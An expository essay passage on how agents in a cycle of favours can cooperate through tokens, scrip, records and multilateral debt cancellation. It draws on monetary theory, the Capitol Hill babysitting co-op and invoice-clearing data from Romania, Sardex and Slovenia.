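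A blockchain can transfer the title to Carol's Cadillac, but it can't verify that the engine works. Herlihy's result on strong connection depends on every transfer of value appearing on a blockchain. He notes that it would fail if Carol had a drone drop the car in Alice's driveway. An afternoon's teaching or a month's nursing can't be locked up in advance, and a contract that held payment until the work was done would need someone to judge the work. Dividing the work into small pieces helps only if the recipient can judge each piece when it arrives. Computers can check a block of data against a published hash, but a pupil may not know for months whether the lessons were useful.

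Even kidney exchanges have this problem, though carelessness is rarely the cause. *Early graft losses* (2021) studied exchanged kidneys that never worked after the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 91% of transplants from paired exchange are still working after five years, compared with 95% of those from unrelated donors, though differences between the patients may explain the gap. Programmes can reduce the risk by inspecting kidneys beforehand. After some chains broke because of foreseeable medical problems, the National Kidney Registry began requiring hospitals to share scans of each donor's kidneys and to do a further test if a donor's kidney function is low. But if a kidney fails in its third year, the patient's own donor has already given one to somebody else and cannot take it back.

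## Tokens and credit

A, B and C don't have to exchange everything at once if they have something to pay with. The simplest case is ordinary money. If A helps B for 2 euros, both gain 1, whatever C does. The ring becomes three separate trades, and each goes ahead if the help is worth more than it costs. This rules out B's help to C in the ring with ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2.

Agent A values the euros because it can spend them outside the ring. A token that only ring members accept can also work, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other.

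### A token that travels against the help

Suppose B starts with the only token and uses it to buy help from A. A then uses it to buy help from C, and C uses it to buy help from B.

| Round | Help | Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A helps B | B to A | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | C helps A | A to C | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | B helps C | C to B | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Over three rounds, each agent gives help once, receives it once and nets 2. Each trade involves only two agents, and each gets something the other has.

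None of the works discussed below states when agents in a fixed ring will accept such a token, but we can derive the condition. If A accepts, it pays c now and buys help worth b in the next round. In a ring of N agents, the token comes round again after N rounds. The value to A of accepting now and every time after that is therefore

V = −c + δb + δ^N V, which gives V = (δb − c)/(1 − δ^N).

If A refuses, B can offer the token again in the next round, so A only postpones V. If A never accepts, it gets 0. Accepting is therefore best if V is positive, and A is at least no worse off by accepting if

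δ ≥ c/b.

The length of the ring affects the size of V but not its sign. In the running example, the threshold is 1/3 for any ring, the same as under public monitoring.

A only has to recognise a genuine token and make sure that B hands it over in return for the help, so it doesn't need to know how anyone has behaved in the past. An agent that refuses to help will soon have no token and can't buy help until it earns one, so nobody has to decide whom to punish.

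However, the single token allows only one act of help per round, when all N agents could be helping. Each member of a ring of three therefore nets 2/3 per round instead of 2, and each member of a ring of ten nets only 0.2.

A works for the token only because it expects C to do the same in the next round. If A expects C to refuse, A should refuse too, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, find that this equilibrium always exists for money that has no use of its own.

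If the agents know which round is last, a token earned in that round buys nothing, so they have no reason to accept one. By the same backward reasoning that undermines tit-for-tat, the token then has no value in earlier rounds either. *Money Is Memory* (Dentler, 2026) notes that a bond avoids this problem because its issuer has promised to redeem it, but then somebody has to enforce the promise.

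If there is no last round, tokens can sustain cooperation without a cycle. Dentler describes an endless chain of generations in which the young give food to the old in return for money, then spend the money when they are old. Every helper has a successor who will give food for the money, whereas the first helper in an ordinary open chain gets nothing in return.

### Which goods become money

Jevons began his chapter on barter with Mademoiselle Zélie, a Paris singer who gave a concert in the Society Islands. In the passage, which Fayazmanesh quotes, her share of the takings was three pigs, 23 turkeys, 44 chickens, 5,000 coconuts and a lot of fruit. These goods might have sold for 4,000 francs in Paris. Livestock and fruit make poor money because they are expensive to keep.

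Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On money as a medium of exchange*, made storage costs the centre of a model in which the traders' own choices determine which goods serve as money. Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, restate the model and extend it. There are many traders of three types, whose wants form a cycle:

| | Makes | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | good 2 | good 1 |
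| Type 2 | good 3 | good 2 |
| Type 3 | good 1 | good 3 |

Traders meet in random pairs and can store one unit of one good at a time. Good 1 is the cheapest to store and good 3 the most expensive. No two types of trader want each other's products, so somebody has to accept a good they don't want.

Type 2 does this readily. It swaps its good 3 for good 1, which costs less to store and which type 1 wants. It later uses good 1 to buy good 2, so good 1 becomes money. Type 3 never gives up good 1 for good 2, because that would only raise its storage costs.

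Type 1 can keep its good 2 until it meets a type 2 trader who has good 1, or it can swap good 2 for good 3, pay more for storage, and use good 3 to buy good 1 from type 3. The outcome depends on how much more good 3 costs to store per period than good 2. If the difference is more than about 17% of the discounted value of consuming a unit of the good it wants, type 1 refuses good 3, and good 1 is the only money. If the difference is less than about 14%, type 1 accepts good 3, and goods 1 and 3 both serve as money.

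Between these limits, type 1 traders can't all do the same thing. If they all refuse good 3, type 2 traders hold more of it and less of good 1, so accepting good 3 becomes worthwhile. If they all accept it, type 2 traders have more of good 1 to offer, so accepting good 3 is no longer worthwhile. Kehoe and colleagues show that in equilibrium only some type 1 traders accept good 3, about half if the difference is 15%. They also find cases in which the goods used as money change in a regular cycle even though tastes and costs stay the same.

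Nobody can store a favour, so agents who exchange favours in a ring need a token that has no use except as payment. Kiyotaki and Wright found that adding such a token can improve welfare even in an economy that already uses goods as money.

### Money as a record of past help

A's token is evidence that A has helped somebody. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Money is Memory* (1996) develops this idea for economies in which nobody can make binding promises. It compares money with "memory", which means that agents know the full history of everyone with whom they have had direct or indirect contact. Kocherlakota proves that agents with memory can achieve anything that agents with money can, and sometimes more.

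The proof uses the record to imitate money. Dentler explains it with a cycle of three nationalities who meet at random. The French make wine and want cigarettes, the Greeks make cigarettes and want paper, and the Swedes make paper and want wine. We take away the money and label everyone who held it "good" and everyone else "bad". When a bad agent meets a good one who wants its product, the bad agent makes the product and gives it to the good one, and the two exchange labels. A good label gets an agent exactly what a coin did, so the agents have the same reason to earn it.

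A full record also allows a better rule, under which agents give their product to anyone who wants it and all giving stops if someone refuses. In Dentler's version of the monetary economy, half the agents hold a coin, and agents with a coin can't produce. Many meetings therefore end without a trade because the buyer has no coin or the seller already has one. When the benefit is three times the cost, Dentler's formulas give a minimum δ of 0.75 with money but only 0.6 with the record. (Both are higher than c/b because agents may wait many rounds for the right partner.) In Dentler's own example, where the cost is a fifth of the benefit and δ is 0.7, the record is worth 0.89 to every agent, while money is worth 0.41 to those who start with a coin and 0.03 to the rest.

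Dentler attributes part of this gap to the simplifying assumption that nobody can hold more than one coin. The record's advantage therefore depends partly on how the money works. More generally, tokens are useful when agents can't see or remember what others did, so A, B and C don't need them under public monitoring.

*Money versus memory* examines records of an agent's own actions and opportunities that contain nothing about its partners' past. Such a record can support the best outcome even if it covers only the very recent past. Money may still matter if the record leaves out the agent's opportunities. One reason is that, in a ring, others who know only that B didn't help can't tell whether B refused C or C never asked.

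### Too few tokens and too many

More tokens allow more agents to help at once, but only up to a point. Suppose each agent tries to spend a token in every round, and works only if it starts the round with fewer than two. It can buy and sell in the same round. Once the tokens have spread out, a ring of three settles into the following pattern:

| Tokens in the ring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
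|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of help per round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With one or two tokens in total, some agents can't pay for help. With four or five, at least one agent always has two, so it can skip a round's work and still buy help in the next round. With six, everyone has enough tokens to skip work, so nobody works and there is no help to buy.

Three tokens, one for each agent, allow full cooperation. An agent that refuses to work saves c and has no token in the next round, which costs it b, so the threshold is again δ ≥ c/b. If A refuses B once, the payoffs are:

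| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: A refuses B | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Round 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Round 3 onwards | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In round 2, A has no token to pay C, and B, who has two tokens, helps no one. All three agents end up 2 worse off than if A had helped. Under the standing rule, B lost 3 and C gained 1. The loss is more even with tokens, but the group misses three acts of help instead of two.

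In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) studied the same problem in large groups that use scrip, an artificial currency. In each round, one randomly chosen agent needs a service. If it has a dollar of scrip, it pays an agent who is able and willing to provide the service. Agents don't know when they will next need something, so they keep a reserve. Each one volunteers only while it has less scrip than a threshold, because a dollar it won't spend for a long time isn't worth working for today.

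Adding scrip makes the group better off at first, because fewer agents run out. But it also leads agents to lower their thresholds. When some agents stop working sooner, the others can more easily earn a dollar when they need one, so they lower their thresholds too. Above a critical amount of scrip, the only equilibrium in threshold strategies is one in which nobody works. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. It is sudden, unlike the gradual decline in the ring of three. The best amount of scrip is just below the critical one, so a designer who aims for it risks causing a crash.

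In a large group, the average amount of scrip per agent matters, not the total. A designer can change the price instead of the supply, since doubling the price has the same effect as halving everyone's scrip. Kash and colleagues advise against giving scrip to newcomers, because agents could leave and rejoin to collect more.

Generous members have the same effect as extra scrip. Suppose a helper loses a tenth of what the recipient gains, each agent needs help about once a day, and each can meet 1% of requests. If more than 1,145 agents help for free, nobody else has any reason to help, however large the group is. Hoarders instead take scrip out of circulation, which hurts the others, but they can also prevent a crash because they never stop wanting more scrip.

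The best-known real case is a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington, which Sweeney and Sweeney used to illustrate monetary theory in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977). As Kash and colleagues retell it, parents paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. Many couples wanted to save coupons for later, so they went out less and looked for more chances to babysit. But couples could earn coupons only when others went out, so hardly anyone could save. Requiring members to go out a certain number of times didn't solve the problem. Issuing more coupons did, until most couples had so many that they no longer wanted to babysit.

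Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) quotes an explanation for this second shortage. The cooperative's constitution fixed the price at one unit of scrip per half hour, so the price could not rise when there were too many coupons. The case fits the model well but is a single anecdote. Zaman describes the original analysis as intuitive and heuristic and offers a formal model instead.

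### Debts that cancel round a ring

Kash and colleagues suggest that scrip systems might work better if members could borrow. Credit can also replace tokens. Suppose each agent records the help it owes its neighbours and the help they owe it. After a round in which all three help, B owes A one act of help, A owes C one, and C owes B one. B cannot repay A by helping it, but each agent owes as much as it is owed, so they can cancel all three debts and start another round.

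A helps B on credit because B's debt will offset what A owes C. If B refuses C, the cycle of debts is incomplete and B still owes A. If each tab is limited to one act, A then refuses B until B has helped C. A single refusal has the same effect on everyone's payoffs as in the ring with one token each, and the threshold for δ is again c/b. The agents don't need tokens, but they have to agree on who owes what, and someone has to find the cycle.

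Firms can also cancel unpaid invoices that form a circle. If B owes A 100 euros, A owes C 80 and C owes B 50, they can take 50 off each debt, leaving 50, 30 and 0. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (Fleischman and Buchman, 2026) calls this multilateral set-off and distinguishes it from netting. Set-off leaves the remaining debts between the same firms, while netting replaces each firm's debts with a single amount to pay or receive. Netting through a clearing house reduces the total further when no cash is available, but the clearing house takes on the risk that a firm won't pay.

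*Cycles Protocol* (Buchman, Dini and colleagues, 2025) observes that every ordinary payment is also a cycle. If Alice has money in the bank and owes Bob, the bank owes Alice, Alice owes Bob, and Bob is willing to have the bank owe him. Completing the cycle cancels Alice's debt and leaves the bank owing Bob. Firms need cash where their debts alone don't form a cycle.

Set-off can cancel more debt when more of the debt lies on cycles. In *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs*, de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula (2026) tested two methods on 133,191 Romanian invoices from 2021, worth 19.67 billion euros. Cancelling cycles removed 21% of the debt, and only 23% of the firms were on any cycle. The second method also shortens open chains, so if A owes B and B owes C, A pays C directly. This method removed 54% of the debt, but C then has to rely on payment from A, a firm it may never have dealt with.

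*Liquidity-Saving through Obligation-Clearing and Mutual Credit* (2020) used records from Sardex, a network of firms that pay each other in its own credits. Nearly all of its 3,199 firms were connected through cycles. In a simulation that treated their 2019 transactions as unpaid debts in euros, set-off reduced net internal debt by about 25%. Adding mutual credit, which let each firm run up a limited debt to the network, raised the reduction to about 50%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the Romanian one because the measures differ.

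Slovenia has cleared debts between firms nationally since the early 1990s. The amount cleared was 7.58% of GDP in 1992, when the new country was in recession, but only 1.89% in 2012 and 0.5% in 2019. Fleischman and Buchman report that in May 2016, firms submitted debts of 381 million euros and cleared 25.6 million, or about 7%. The system depends heavily on specialised firms that provide finance. These firms accounted for only 12.8% of the debt, but their links completed many of the longer cycles. When Fleischman and Buchman removed the firms from 111 months of data, the amount cleared fell by 55.5% on average.

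These figures show that cycles of debt are common enough to be worth finding, though some of the researchers work for companies that develop or run such systems. The debts already existed and creditors could go to court to collect them, so cancelling them is easier than persuading A to help B in the first place. The studies don't measure whether firms gave each other more credit because they expected some of it to cancel out.

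### Where nobody can pay

In some cycles, the law forbids agents from paying each other instead of trading favors. The ban on selling kidneys is the clearest example. Vouchers for a future transplant are a partial substitute for money, but each is reserved for a chosen patient and can't circulate. Legislators can also support each other's bills but may not sell their votes. If each of three legislators needs the support of another who wants nothing from them in return, they need an agreement that includes all three.

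In other cases, the agents have no means of payment. Animals can't issue tokens, and the software agents in the coin game could only move and collect coins. Even if B has a token, it can't pay A for help if it doesn't know who A is or has no way to pass the token to A. For example, people can't pay a stranger who holds a door for them and walks on.

Timing can also rule out tokens. If A, B and C can each help only once, and all in the same round, a token that is worthless outside the ring gives A no reason to work. Euros would still give A a reason, but if the three have no money that outsiders accept and nobody will enforce their debts, they still have to find a way for all of them to help together.
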